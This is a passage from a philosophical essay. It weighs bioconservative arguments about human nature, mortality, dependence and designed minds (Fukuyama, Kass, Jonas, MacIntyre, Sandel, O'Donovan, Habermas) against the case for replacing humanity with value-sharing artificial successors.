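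In *Transhumanism*, a reply to Fukuyama's article of the same name, Bostrom finds three assumptions in Fukuyama's case: that there is a unique human essence, that only those who have it can have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. Bostrom doubts all three, but his best point is against the claim about rights. If a visitor from space had consciousness and moral agency like ours, we would not deny her moral status because she lacked a human essence.

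Fukuyama could accept this and say that a shared human nature is one good basis for equal rights, but not the only possible one. That view is more plausible, but he could then no longer use Factor X against conscious successors, since they might have the same rights on some other basis.

Fukuyama can also answer Bostrom with an argument his book draws from Friedrich Nietzsche. Once there is no clear line around humanity, there will be gradations within it too, and the strong will feel free to rule the weak. Bostrom has to choose a capacity that gives a being full moral status, and some will have more of that capacity than others. A natural response is that rights can depend on passing a threshold. Voting works this way, since a well-informed woman of forty has the same single vote as a careless man of nineteen. The philosopher Allen Buchanan takes a similar view of moral status, holding that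 anyone who can be accountable for reasons has the full status of a person and that greater ability adds nothing to it.

If there is a threshold of moral status between dogs and people, there might be another above people. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) discusses the fear that enhancement could produce beings with a higher moral status than ours, which might make it permissible to harm us in ways that are now forbidden. Many people think it is permissible to kill mice for research that saves human lives, and beings far above us might think the same about us. Douglas argues that Buchanan's answer to this worry fails, and outlines one of his own.

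Fukuyama can also argue that the balance of power would be different with posthumans. In Bostrom's historical examples, a powerful group extended rights to weaker people. Posthumans could be more powerful than we are, so whether we would grant them rights matters less than whether they would respect ours. Even if they ought to respect our rights, as Bostrom could reply, that obligation would not ensure that they did.

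Fukuyama's view has since become less strict. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* (2025), Walker asked him whether he would have denied rights to Neanderthals. Fukuyama replied that it would depend on which parts of Factor X mattered most. He said Neanderthals would deserve protection from pain and from having their babies taken away, but perhaps not the vote if they never developed beyond a mental age of seven. He compared his dog to a child of three or four, saying it has real emotions but should not vote.

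This is sensible, but it makes Factor X much less all-or-nothing. If a being with some of the relevant qualities deserves some rights, a being with all of those qualities should deserve all the rights, whether or not it has human genes.

### Rubin's case against machine successors

Writers soon used ideas like these against AI succession. Charles Rubin's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003) criticised Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who wrote *Beyond Humanity*. Rubin called them "extinctionists" because they both predicted and welcomed the end of biological humanity. Moravec resented having insistent drives that he could never fully satisfy. He also believed that a person is essentially a pattern of activity in the head and body, that "the rest is jelly", and that someone who copied their pattern into a machine would survive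 there.

Rubin's first objection is that there is no continuity between us and such machines. A man of 45 is not quite the person he was at 16, because his longings and duties have changed along with his body. A machine with perfect memory, new senses and far faster thoughts would differ from him much more. Rubin says it would relate to the original person as an adult relates to a baby photograph, with only other people's word that the baby is him. Moravec partly concedes the point. He expects his immortals to replace their parts bit by bit to keep up with competitors, until their old memories are at best in a "dusty archive".

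This is a good objection to the promise that *we* will live forever as software. Shiller does not claim that his artificial creatures would be us, and our children aren't us either, so the objection is much weaker against his view.

Rubin also argues that we cannot call the machines' world better than ours, because we have no reason to expect them to share our idea of what is good. A lemur could not have imagined a good human life, and it would be frightened and confused in our world. We are probably closer to the lemur than the machines would be to us. The machines might not keep the human traits of love, curiosity and compassion, and Rubin notes that even Kurzweil expects about half of their computing power to go to security. But if their world is so alien, we cannot say that it would be worse than ours either. It follows only that we have no reason to give up a life we know is worth having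 for one we can't assess. Even that doesn't apply to successors that share our idea of what is good.

The rest of Rubin's argument is closer to Kass's. Rubin denies that humanity can be reduced to intelligence, and says that love, courage and charity are inseparable from human finitude. He recalls a Jewish story about a pious carter whom God allows to remain a carter in the world to come, because that is what he most wants. The extinctionists, by contrast, assume that anyone would accept a better mind without a body.

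### Replacement or inequality

Walker's interview with Fukuyama contains the most useful question for deciding what Fukuyama's argument supports. Walker suggested that if a switch could turn everyone into the same kind of posthuman, Fukuyama would find this less bad than a change that reached some people before others. Fukuyama replied that several dangers were mixed together, but he did not say that everyone would lose their dignity. One of the most powerful dangers, he said, was unanticipated consequences. Evolution had shaped our emotions over hundreds of thousands of years, so planners were likely to get results that no one had thought of.

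In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama argues that without aggression we could not defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love. He may be wrong about jealousy, but his general point that our virtues are tied to our vices makes it harder to accept Shiller's assumption that designers could easily leave our vices out. Still, this is a warning about design mistakes, and there are none in the imagined future where our successors turn out as kind and happy as we are.

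Fukuyama's argument about equal rights fails the replacement test because it gives no reason to object to successors peacefully replacing humans. If humans have died out and the successors are all of one kind, there is no group for another to dominate. Equal rights protect people who exist, but they don't require that more people come into existence. They would forbid anyone to sterilise the last human generations or drive them from their homes, but they would allow those generations to have no children, which is all that happens in a peaceful replacement.

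The result of the sharing test depends on what Factor X is. If human genes are an essential part of it, successors cannot have it, but Fukuyama then has to explain why the genes deserve respect rather than the capacities they produce. If the capacities matter instead, successors could have them too. His remarks on machines suggest that he thinks the capacities matter. Walker records that in the book Fukuyama calls the full range of human emotions at least as important to dignity as reason, because our values come from those emotions, and says it is impossible to see how machines would acquire emotions. Fukuyama would not need to make that prediction about machines if their lack of human genes already ruled them out. In 2025 he told Walker that an inner life of feeling was crucial for believing that an AI was really a human being, though he had no idea how anyone would know whether it had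 one.

The argument is strong where it applies. Hardly anyone thinks a majority may enslave a minority, however much the majority would enjoy it, and the same should hold for a majority of posthumans and a minority of humans.

Kass's argument does better on replacement, because a world without humans would have none of the excellence peculiar to human lives. It only partly succeeds on sharing. Successors could be generous and honest, but Kass thinks that people aspire because they are needy and mortal, and that "pure reason and pure mind have no aspiration". If he is right, an artificial mind that could not feel hunger or loneliness, or die, might never have a reason to build a house or write a love song. But his account does not rule out artificial minds designed to be needy and mortal too, and Kass would then have to explain what is special about human need.

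The weight of his argument is hard to judge. He says no technological future deserves our assent if it fails to protect the dignity of everyday life. But there are many kinds of excellence, and he offers no way to compare bathing a child with something our successors might do equally well in their own way. He complains that transhumanists have no standard for judging whether their new creature would be better than *Homo sapiens*. We can use his own standard, human flourishing, to judge when a human life is going badly, but not whether another kind of life would be worse.

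Fukuyama's argument therefore shows that unequal kinds of beings might live together very badly, not that humans must never be replaced. This matters even for a peaceful succession, because it would take time. During Shiller's gradual replacement, a dwindling human minority would live for generations among beings who surpassed them in everything that brings power. Fukuyama says that liberalism and democracy presuppose human equality, and it is hard to see how they would survive in such a society. People who found Shiller's outcome attractive would still have good reason to refuse the transition unless they could be confident that the successors would treat the last humans as equals.

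## Body, dependence and death as sources of value

Kass's claim that people aspire because they are needy and mortal is one of several arguments that human limits are good for us. These arguments concern three limits: having a body with needs, depending on other people, and having to die. It helps to consider the limits separately because a mind could have one without the others. The gods of Greek myth, for example, had bodies and parents but never died.

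Courage shows that limits can also be connected with good things in different ways. A firefighter who enters a burning house to save a stranger's child is brave because she might die. If she were fireproof and had nothing else to lose, the same act would be kind but not brave. So courage requires the possibility of loss. It doesn't follow that this possibility is valuable in itself, and nobody would put firefighters in more danger for its own sake. Courage may even be only the best response to a bad situation, like a surgeon's skill with gunshot wounds. No one would regret it if that skill became useless because people had stopped shooting each other.

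Courage requires only that people can lose something they care about, so they don't have to be mortal to have it. An accountant who reports her employer's fraud risks losing her job and most of her friends, and she could take the same risk if she were going to live forever. An artificial mind could also be courageous if it cared about something it could lose.

### Having a body that needs things

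Jonas thought that a being has a stake in the world because it has needs. He explained why in "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality", a March 1991 lecture in Amsterdam that appears in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (2009).

Jonas starts from the different ways in which things last. A stone remains the same stone without having to do anything. A living thing lasts only through metabolism, the continual exchange of matter with its surroundings. If a biologist examined a tortoise twice, many years apart, and found exactly the same atoms in it, she would conclude that it had died soon after her first visit. A living tortoise does not depend on any particular matter, but it must keep taking in more. Jonas calls this condition need. An atom would still exist if everything around it vanished, but an organism has to keep itself in existence and may fail at any moment.

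Things can therefore go well or badly for a tortoise, but not for a stone. Jonas also argues that creatures cling to life only because they could lose it, and that by clinging to it they affirm that it is worth having. He asks whether mortality might be the only way value could enter a universe that otherwise had none. Feeling made the risk of death worthwhile, he argues, because nothing can be worthwhile except to a being that feels. He suspects that feeling began very faintly in the first cells, though he admits that nobody can know.

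On this account, need is a burden with no value in itself, but nothing would have value without it. If Jonas is right, need matters far more here than danger does in the case of courage. But he shows at most how value began. Feeling may have arisen in creatures struggling to stay alive and still be possible in a creature that is perfectly safe, just as writing arose largely for keeping accounts and is now used for love letters. We also don't value only what we might lose, since people can enjoy a string quartet without worrying about going deaf.

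The lecture also supports a claim that Jonas left unsupported in 1972, that humanity should continue even if unhappiness permanently outweighed happiness. He suspects that misery does outweigh joy in human life, but he thinks we should ask those who suffer most and give their answer double weight. Very few of them choose suicide, and he concludes that they value being conscious whatever the balance of pleasure and pain. The rarity of suicide is some evidence for his view, although fear of dying could partly explain it. But the sufferers cling to feeling and being a self, and an artificial mind that could feel might cling to those too.

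Jonas still influences debate about whether an artificial mind could feel. Hverven (2021) notes that his account of metabolism is a central inspiration for enactivism, a school of cognitive science that explains minds through the activity of living bodies. Several recent writers use similar ideas to contrast AI with organisms. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a data centre's hardware has no interest in the survival of the AI model it runs. If someone cuts the power, the chips stop executing instructions but remain intact. An organism begins to decay as soon as its metabolism stops, because it stays intact only by maintaining itself. The contrast is not quite this sharp, since a frozen human embryo can resume its metabolism after years of suspension.

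*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) finds a similar contrast in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results. The program usually maximises the sum of its expected future rewards, with each multiplied by a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. According to the paper, this discounting is meant to keep the sum finite and does not represent mortality. When an attempt ends, the program starts again, so it has "infinite lives" and nothing at stake.

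The point about γ is weaker than it looks. Suppose that an agent valued all rewards equally but had only a 99 per cent chance of surviving each step. Its chance of surviving to collect the reward at step *t* would be 0.99 to the power *t*, so it would maximise the same sum as an immortal agent with γ set at 0.99. On average, it would live long enough to collect a hundred rewards. We can't tell from the formula alone whether an agent is mortal. The point about resetting is better, because an agent that always gets another try has less to lose, but an engineer could choose not to reset it.

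In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that putting a computer in a robot body would not be enough to make it conscious. Building on work by Alexander Lerchner, they describe how a robot's sensors turn light and pressure into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into digits, a program manipulates the digits, and motors turn the results into movement. In their view, the program works only on numbers and is as cut off from the world as it was without the robot. Human eyes also turn light into electrical signals, so the argument also depends on their claim that computation is only a description that observers apply to physical processes. They think consciousness depends on processes grounded in metabolism, but they do not rule out creating it artificially.

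The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and he defended the idea again in a January 2026 essay in Noema. Yet he too is open to conscious AI if it is "in some relevant sense alive", according to the commentary *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

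In *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024), William Stewart argues that humans should not hand over leadership of the universe to AI, however clever it becomes, because only beings with a central nervous system can feel the consequences of what they do. He argues that we know murder is wrong partly because we know what pain and loss are like. An AI would have "no skin in the game" and might stop being kind as soon as its calculations came out against kindness. Stewart says that nobody can manufacture or simulate a nervous system, because it has to grow. But this would not rule out an artificial being whose makers grew a nervous system for it.

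If these writers are right about computers, good successors will be much harder to build than Shiller assumes. But value-sharing successors are conscious by definition, so an argument that computers can't feel is no reason to prefer humans to them. To give one, a bioconservative would have to show that a mind could feel and still be worse off because it needs nothing.

### Depending on other people

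In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre complains that moral philosophers usually present sick and disabled people only as possible objects of kindness from others who are "continuously rational, healthy, and untroubled" (quoted in Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre’s Philosophy of Mercy’s Clandestine Work in a Secular World*). He objects to treating the disabled as a separate group. In passages that appear in Patheos' *MacIntyre’s Revelatory Argument About Disability*, he points out that everyone depends on others in early childhood, most people do so again in old age, and there are usually periods of illness or injury in between.

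MacIntyre thinks people can reason for themselves only because they have depended on others, in what he calls networks of giving and receiving. The review *Dependent Rational Animals* (2000) summarises his argument that children learn to reason independently only if their teachers are generous enough to encourage it, and that adults still need others to help correct their mistakes. The networks require justice and courage, but also what he calls virtues of acknowledged dependence. One of these is mercy, which means helping people in urgent need, including strangers, without calculating what one will get in return. On this view, Aristotle's great-souled man, who likes to forget what he has received from others, lacks an important virtue.

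MacIntyre's claim is about the relationships that grow up around need, and he does not say that it is good to be injured or paralysed. In passages collected by For Work / Against Work, a website on debates about work, he calls these relationships "constitutive means" to human good, meaning that they are part of a good life as well as a way to achieve one. Similarly, rehearsing with friends helps people play a quartet well, but it is also part of what they value about being in a quartet. A bus to a concert is only a means of getting there, and a faster way would do as well.

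We would be glad to lose some forms of dependence but might miss others. If doctors could prevent every stroke, families would have fewer chances to nurse stroke patients, and nobody would think them worse off. But if children were born fully educated, parents would never teach a daughter to read, and she would have no memory of learning. Many people would consider that a loss. Some forms of dependence therefore seem necessary for goods we would not want to give up, while others are only misfortunes that good people respond to well.

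The hardest cases for MacIntyre are people who can never give anything back. He says that a community flourishes insofar as need gives its members reasons to act, and he treats the well-being of its least capable members as an important sign of how well it is doing. *Why care for the severely disabled?* (2014) argues that his theory has trouble explaining why such people belong to the community, since he bases communities on shared practices they may be unable to take part in. Of the four reasons he gives for caring for them, the article finds three inadequate and the other incomplete.

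MacIntyre's theory does give a reason to dislike one kind of successor to humanity. An old man in the last human generation might be looked after perfectly by machines that never tire, fall ill or need advice, but he could do nothing for them in return. A society of only such machines would have no use for mercy. But not every artificial mind would be like this. Any mind that could make mistakes would need others to correct it, and designers could let minds begin in ignorance and learn from older ones. MacIntyre's account of giving and receiving does not require the participants to be human.

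### Having to die

The best-known bioconservative defence of mortality is Kass's essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published in First Things and adapted from a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in May 2000. "L'chaim", meaning "to life", is a Jewish toast. Kass had been surprised to find Jewish experts untroubled by cloning and enthusiastic about the search for immortality. He agrees that life is good, but argues that a limited lifespan is good for each of us.

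Kass argues that a finite life has four benefits. The first is interest. He doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more tennis, or that Don Juan would be happier after seducing 1,250 women instead of 1,000. The second is seriousness, since people who know their time is short have a reason to do something worthwhile with it. Homer's gods are immortal, and they spend much of their time idly watching mortals. Third, a limited life makes us value beauty and love more, as flowers may move us partly because they will wither. Fourth, mortals can risk or give up their lives for something better than survival. "The immortals cannot be noble," Kass writes. In the *Odyssey*, the nymph Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal if he stays with her, but he chooses to go home to his mortal wife.

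These benefits are less closely tied to death than Kass suggests. The tennis example shows that extra years might add less enjoyment than earlier ones did, not that they would make a life worse. People who lived much longer would still face deadlines. A father would have only a few years to know his daughter as a small child, even if they both lived for a thousand years. Mountains can be as beautiful as flowers, although they last far longer.

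Kass's argument about nobility is better. An immortal cannot die for a friend, and there may be no full substitute for that sacrifice. She would lack one form of nobility, perhaps the highest, but she could still act nobly, for example by accepting a century of imprisonment to protect someone.

Kass allows that people who love learning may not need death to spur them on, because there is never too much time in which to understand things, and that the best friendships might go on growing indefinitely. He thinks such cases are rare among humans, but they might be common among artificial minds, so these exceptions matter more for succession than they did for Kass. If successors spent their time on understanding and friendship, they would lose much less by being immortal than he thinks we would.

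Jonas gives a more careful account of the value of death. He calls the constant possibility of dying the burden of mortality, and the certainty of eventually dying its blessing. Part of the blessing is that the old make room for the young. Borrowing Arendt's term "natality" for the fact that each of us is a new arrival in the world, he argues that humanity depends on a steady supply of people who see things for the first time. On a crowded planet, there can be many newcomers only if others die. Jonas also thinks it important that sexual reproduction makes every newcomer different.

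Someone might accept that this benefits humanity and still want to be an exception. Jonas replies that endless life would be bad for the exception too. He sets aside the senility of the Struldbruggs, the immortals in *Gulliver's Travels*, since medicine might prevent it, but argues that memory would still be a problem. A brain can hold only so much, so a person who lived forever would either lose the past, and with it their identity, or live in the past and understand less and less of the present. Jonas, then in his late eighties, says that he could still enjoy the works of art he had grown old with, but that contemporary art was foreign to him.

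Bernard Williams, who later also defended preferring one's own species, reached a similar conclusion in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case". The title comes from a Karel Čapek play in which Elina Makropulos takes an elixir that keeps her the same age for three hundred years. She grows bored with everything, stops taking it and dies. Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. Some are conditional on being alive, such as wanting one's teeth not to hurt. Others, which he calls categorical, give us a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a novel. Williams argues that death is normally bad because it frustrates categorical desires, but that in an endless life a woman whose character stayed the same would eventually exhaust hers. If her character changed enough to give her new ones, he doubts that the prospect of that future would give her a reason now to want to live forever.

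Critics usually reply that long lives need not be dull. Many pleasures don't wear out, and someone who has eaten well a thousand times can still look forward to dinner. How soon people get bored seems to depend on their temperament, so Elina may have been unlucky in hers. Gradual change is also less alarming than Williams suggests. A woman of seventy may share hardly any desires with the girl she was at eight, but the girl had good reason to want to reach seventy.

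Even if Williams is right, his argument doesn't support a fixed human lifespan. If boredom is the only problem with a very long life, being able to end it is a sufficient remedy, and Elina could stop taking the elixir when she had had enough. Jonas's worry about memory is also much weaker for artificial minds, since engineers might give them more memory. His argument about newcomers applies better to them, because a civilisation of a trillion copies of one contented mind would lack new perspectives. Its designers could avoid this, though, by making each mind different.

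Neither Kass nor Jonas accepts their opponents' objection that praise for mortality is an argument against medicine. Kass says there is no virtue in the death of a child or a young adult, and Jonas says civilisation has a duty to fight premature death everywhere. The political scientist Diana Schaub, a member of Kass's council, denies in Cato Unbound's *Eros and Thanatos* that she wants to ban research on ageing. She would rather spend money on fighting malnutrition and childhood disease, which keep many people from living out a normal life.

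Curing measles in children leaves everyone mortal, but treatments for old age are harder to judge, because each one offers a little more life and none seems to be the one that goes too far. Kass asks how many extra years would be reasonable, starting with ten, and admits that we don't know what principle to use, so he can't say when medicine should stop. Schaub points out that people gained only a couple of decades of life expectancy in the last century, so their experience is little guide to living for a thousand years. But it is some guide to living for another twenty, and few people think that their great-grandparents loved more deeply because they could expect to die younger.

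### Limits that a designer chooses

Shiller grants that lives are better when they are constrained, and that getting everything we wanted might make us happy but leave our lives meaningless. But he replies that designers could build constraints into our successors by making creatures that die, gamble too much, or look for love and usually fail to find it. He also doubts that humans happen to have the right amount of hardship, since nobody feels lucky to be at risk of cancer, and parents don't teach their children to waste money so that they will appreciate being solvent later. If there is a best lifespan for intelligent creatures, he thinks it unlikely to be ours, but designers could choose it for our successors.

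Some researchers already want to build artificial agents that are vulnerable and mortal, though not to replace us. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that such agents might look after people more reliably. The agent's sensors, limbs and way of choosing actions would be part of the world it acted in, so damage could blind it or change how it behaved. Some damage would be permanent, with no reset from outside.

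The agent would also try to maintain its "empowerment", roughly its ability to bring about many different futures. Technically, this is the largest amount of information that its actions can convey to its future observations. An agent with two possible actions that always lead to two distinguishable results has one bit of empowerment. A dead agent has none, because it can no longer affect anything. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore try to avoid death and situations that lead to it. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so Christov-Moore and colleagues expect that it would often learn to protect those agents' options, and might come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

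The motive of preserving one's own options explains cooperation better than it explains care. A hospice nurse looks after people who will never widen her options, and MacIntyre's virtue of mercy is meant for such cases. An agent that helped others to preserve its own options might neglect a dying patient. But human compassion may have had similarly selfish origins, and it now extends to the dying.

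The proposal makes it harder to claim that machines can't have needs or die, and it shows why the sharing test is so hard for bioconservatives to pass. If they can describe a valuable feature of human life without mentioning humans or human history, as they can with needing food, having a childhood or facing death, someone might in principle build a being that has it. If they can't, their preference rests on the species or its history, and appealing to bodies and death adds little. Writers like Seth make these features harder to copy by requiring something close to real life, but an artificial organism with a real metabolism would still not be human.

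A bioconservative might reply that a limit does not have the same value if a designer chose it. Shiller admits that overcoming limits we impose on ourselves may add less to our lives than overcoming limits imposed from outside, as climbing a mountain blindfolded for fun may add less than climbing it blind. But a creature designed to die at ninety would have that limit imposed on it from outside, as we do. If it ran into a burning house to save a child, it would be as brave as a human firefighter.

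The designer's choice also gives the creature someone to blame. If a man goes blind at fifty from an inherited disease, there may be nobody who owes him an explanation. If engineers gave an artificial woman eyes that would fail at fifty, because they thought adversity would deepen her character, she could demand one. The fact that people often respond well to blindness would not excuse the engineers, just as a father may not break his son's leg to teach his daughter compassion. They would have a better excuse if she needed the limit to have some other good, as courage requires the possibility of loss. Even then, they should impose no more of it than that good required. Simply causing her blindness would be a favour only if blindness were valuable in itself, and Jonas, MacIntyre and Kass do not claim that for any of the limits they defend.

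A limit that someone could remove may also be hard to keep. The artificial woman would know that the engineers could repair her eyes or cancel her death, and she would have good reason to ask them to. First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) raises the same problem for humans who could live indefinitely. It doubts that "a nonnegotiable, pro-death act of will" could replace natural necessity, because people can hardly accept their own destruction once it is no longer inevitable. Kass's view that ageing gradually loosens our attachment to life also suggests that people accept death partly because their bodies leave them little choice.

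If accepting death depends on being unable to avoid it, successors who could rewrite their own design might never accept it. The same is true of humans with good enough medicine, while successors whose design nobody could alter would be in the same position as our ancestors. So this argument favours beings who can't remove their limits, whether or not they are human. To favour humans in particular, a bioconservative would have to hold that the origin of our limits matters, and that it is better for a being's nature not to have been designed.

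## Children received as gifts and minds made to a design

Parents who have a child in the ordinary way don't know what the child will be like, whereas a company that builds an artificial mind tries to decide this in advance. Several critics of genetic engineering and laboratory conception have argued that this kind of difference matters morally. They were not writing about AI, so an example helps show how their arguments might apply to it.

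Suppose a company builds a conscious artificial teacher. Its staff design her to be patient, honest and happiest in a classroom, and she turns out exactly as they planned. She later learns that they chose these traits. If something is wrong here, it might be that the company made her at all, that it has too much power over her, or that she is worth less than a teacher who was once a child. These would be very different reasons for preferring human children to artificial successors.

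### Mastery and the unbidden

Sandel (2004), in *The Case against Perfection*, argues that parents should appreciate their children as gifts, which means accepting them as they come. We choose friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we don't choose our children, so parenthood teaches what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". A father who hoped for a footballer and got a shy boy who collects beetles learns to love a child he would not have chosen. Sandel thinks genetic design would spoil this even if the parents never bullied the child. He objects to the parents' pride and their "drive to master the mystery of birth", rather than to any loss of the child's autonomy.

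Sandel accepts medicine because he thinks it lets a child's natural capacities flourish, and he doesn't want parents to leave their children alone. May says that parents need both accepting love, which affirms the child as he is, and transforming love, which seeks to improve him. Sandel thinks ambitious parents already overdo the second, and he sees genetic design as moulding a child without accepting him at all. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock replied in 2008 that this is an objection to a style of parenting rather than to genetic design. She has a point, since a relaxed couple might choose a gene for good eyesight and then let their daughter do as she liked, while pushy parents can do a lot of harm without genetic technology, for example by forcing a child to practise the piano.

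Sandel expects society to lose three things if people come to see talents as chosen. The first is humility, because parents who can't control their children's traits learn to live with the unexpected. The second is the limit on our responsibility. Nobody now blames a mother because her son is short, but she would have to answer for his height if she could have chosen it. The third is solidarity. Successful people have a reason to share with others because they know their talents are partly luck. Without that knowledge, they might conclude that they deserved everything they had and that the poor were simply unfit.

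The argument about solidarity is doubtful. A designed person has less reason than anyone to think she is self-made, because she could name the people responsible for her talents. The artificial teacher could hardly take credit for her patience. Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, adds that luck would still matter under perfect genetic control, since two equally gifted people can fare very differently. The point about responsibility is better, but it is less worrying in the case of AI. If the teacher were cruel, people would blame the company, and it would be good that they could.

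The best-known criticism of Sandel comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm. As Kurtulmuş explains, she points out that people can want mastery in different ways. Someone who wants it only as a means to something good, such as a child's health, values something besides his own will. Someone who wants mastery for its own sake but also wants other things can still be glad of good things that arrive without his help. Even a person who wants nothing but mastery may act permissibly. Kamm imagines a scientist who seeks a cure for congenital blindness only because he wants power over nature. We might not admire him, but he does nothing wrong by finding the cure.

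Sandel answers that he never meant to condemn people for their motives. According to Kurtulmuş, he says he is concerned with enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being", which threatens practices such as unconditional love. He adds that altering ourselves to suit the world is a loss of power rather than an exercise of freedom, because we ought to alter the world to suit us. Kurtulmuş finds this second point more persuasive. He takes it to mean that someone willing to change anything about herself would hardly be a particular person any more. That is a good reason for existing people to be careful about what they change, but it isn't a reason against creating someone new, who has no earlier self to lose.

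Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, goes further than Kamm, arguing that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness, the refusal to accept any limit. Sandel fears that mastery would leave us with nothing to value outside our own will. But a violin maker masters wood only by learning its limits, and she doesn't decide what sounds good. Respecting other people's wills also means recognizing something outside our own. Even parents who had designed their daughter would find that she had plans of her own.

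Kahane also doesn't see why chance deserves reverence. The Moravian Church, a Protestant movement, once drew lots to decide whether some couples should marry, because its members believed that God's will determined the result. A couple who drew lots without that belief would seem not to care much whether they married. Kahane argues that if God exists, nothing is completely unbidden, and that if God doesn't exist, the unbidden is merely whatever happens, and there is no giver to thank for it. Banning a technology to preserve the unbidden would also be an attempt to control things.

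Kahane is persuasive about chance in general but less so about children. A boy whose parents accepted whatever child they got knows that they aren't checking him against a specification, which is worth something to him whether or not God exists. The artificial teacher lacks that assurance, because her makers did have a specification and would probably have withdrawn her if she hadn't met it. So part of Sandel's argument still holds, though it now concerns what she can expect from her makers rather than their pride. But it doesn't give a reason to prefer humans, since a company could choose a new mind's traits by lottery and promise to keep whoever resulted.

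### Begotten and made

In *Begotten or Made?*, a new edition of lectures on artificial fertilisation he gave in London in 1983, the theologian Oliver O'Donovan (2022) takes his central distinction from the Nicene Creed. This Christian statement of faith, which goes back to a council of bishops in 325, describes the Son of God as "begotten, not made". The bishops meant that the Son was God in exactly the same sense as the Father, and they explained this by analogy with two ways humans bring things into existence, begetting and making.

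People beget children but make tables. A child shares the nature of its parents, who determine what it will be only by being human themselves. A carpenter decides what a table will be and makes it to serve his purposes. His will is, in O'Donovan's phrase, "the law of its being", and O'Donovan says the same of a lecture or a symphony. We may cherish what we make, but only someone we beget can be our companion and equal.

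The two ideas here are that what we beget is like us and that what we make is at our disposal. The first clearly applies to children and the second to tables. The artificial teacher is harder to classify because she resembles us in her feelings and values, but other people decided what she would be.

O'Donovan's general view suggests that she belongs in the same category as the table. The Gospel Coalition's review of his book, *Begotten or Made?*, quotes his principle that "when we start making human beings we necessarily stop loving them". He is thinking of embryo research, where scientists may create an embryo in order to use it. The principle is too strong as a general claim, since a couple who had picked all their daughter's genes might adore her. It also doesn't follow that people may do as they like with those they make. Some American slaveholders encouraged births to have more people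 to own or sell, and that purpose gave them no right to the children.

O'Donovan himself limits the distinction. He says that God made every human being and that all of us are at God's disposal, so being made by God doesn't prevent a creature from being the full equal of other creatures. He is troubled by one creature acting as the maker of another. He bases human equality on our common standing before one heavenly Father, so someone who doesn't share his faith needs a different explanation of why people shouldn't take the maker's role.

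His criticism of technological culture applies more directly to AI succession. He says people in such a culture think of everything they do as making, so they talk of "building" a relationship or "making" a better world. People who want to fashion the future try to control the whole course of events. He contrasts this with acting well, which means doing what the situation calls for and letting the consequences go, as a sailor might launch a boat he can't steer from the shore.

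O'Donovan argues partly against R. G. Edwards, a pioneer of in vitro fertilisation, who said that doing nothing needs defending just as much as a new therapy does. O'Donovan replies that there is a presumption in favour of leaving things alone, though good reasons can overturn it. Shiller, who is suspicious of the distinction between doing and allowing, would side with Edwards. If O'Donovan is right, people who go on having human children don't need to justify it in the way Shiller needs to justify replacing humans. But O'Donovan can leave the future alone because he thinks God governs it, and Kahane would ask why anyone else should trust it to chance. The best non-religious answer is that we know too little to plan the whole future well, but this reason for caution would weaken as we came to understand our successors better.

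### The grown and the made

Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, gives a secular argument against one person designing another. He thinks even unbelievers can learn something from the doctrine that God created people in his own image. God can give people their nature without threatening their freedom because he was never their equal. Parents and children are supposed to become equals, and Habermas thinks they may be unable to if a parent takes God's place by designing the child.

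Habermas begins with the everyday distinction between what has grown and what someone has made. A farmer tending a field and a doctor treating a fever have to work with processes that run by themselves, while a carpenter imposes a shape on wood. He thinks genetic design treats a future person the way the carpenter treats wood.

Suppose that a couple choose genes to give their son a talent for mathematics, and at seventeen he wants to be a musician. He can neglect the talent, as he could if he had it by chance, but he knows that his parents intended it for him. Habermas fears that the son may be unable to see himself as the sole author of his life, because his parents chose part of it before he could object. He may also be unable to see himself as their equal by birth, since the product cannot, as Habermas puts it, "draw up a design for its designer".

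Habermas makes an exception for preventing terrible diseases, because we can assume the future person would agree to it. He thinks we can't assume this about other traits, however attractive they seem. For example, a very good memory can make life harder for someone who would like to forget.

A common objection to Habermas is that he exaggerates the power of genes. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* points out that the genome is not a program but one of many influences on how an organism develops. Wienmeister (2022) replies in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* that such critics focus too much on empirical conditions and misread the argument. The text supports her, since Habermas says that what matters is the son's knowledge of his parents' intention, regardless of how much the genes achieve.

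This reply makes the argument depend heavily on how people would react to learning that they were designed, and Habermas admits that they might shrug and say "so what?". Some people already know that their parents had them to save a marriage or to inherit a farm, and many still think of their lives as their own. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy also doubted that artificial genes could harm anyone's moral standing. Habermas agrees that other people might treat a designed person as an equal, as they do adults who began life in a laboratory dish, but he fears harm to the way she sees herself.

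Supporters of genetic choice also say that parents shape their children anyway, giving them a language, a religion and table manners long before they can consent. Habermas answers that upbringing works through communication, so children can contest it in a way they can't contest their genes. A girl with strict parents can argue with them, and at thirty she can work out why they were strict and decide to live differently.

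But some kinds of upbringing give a child little chance to argue back. Parents who want to raise a tennis champion have to start drilling their daughter when she is too young to refuse, and she can't get those years back. Habermas grants that such training may be as irreversible as genetic design, and says that if so, it is open to the same criticism. This is a fair reply, but it changes his objection from one about making what should have grown to one about irreversibly shaping a person to fit a plan that wasn't hers, whether by training or by genetic design.

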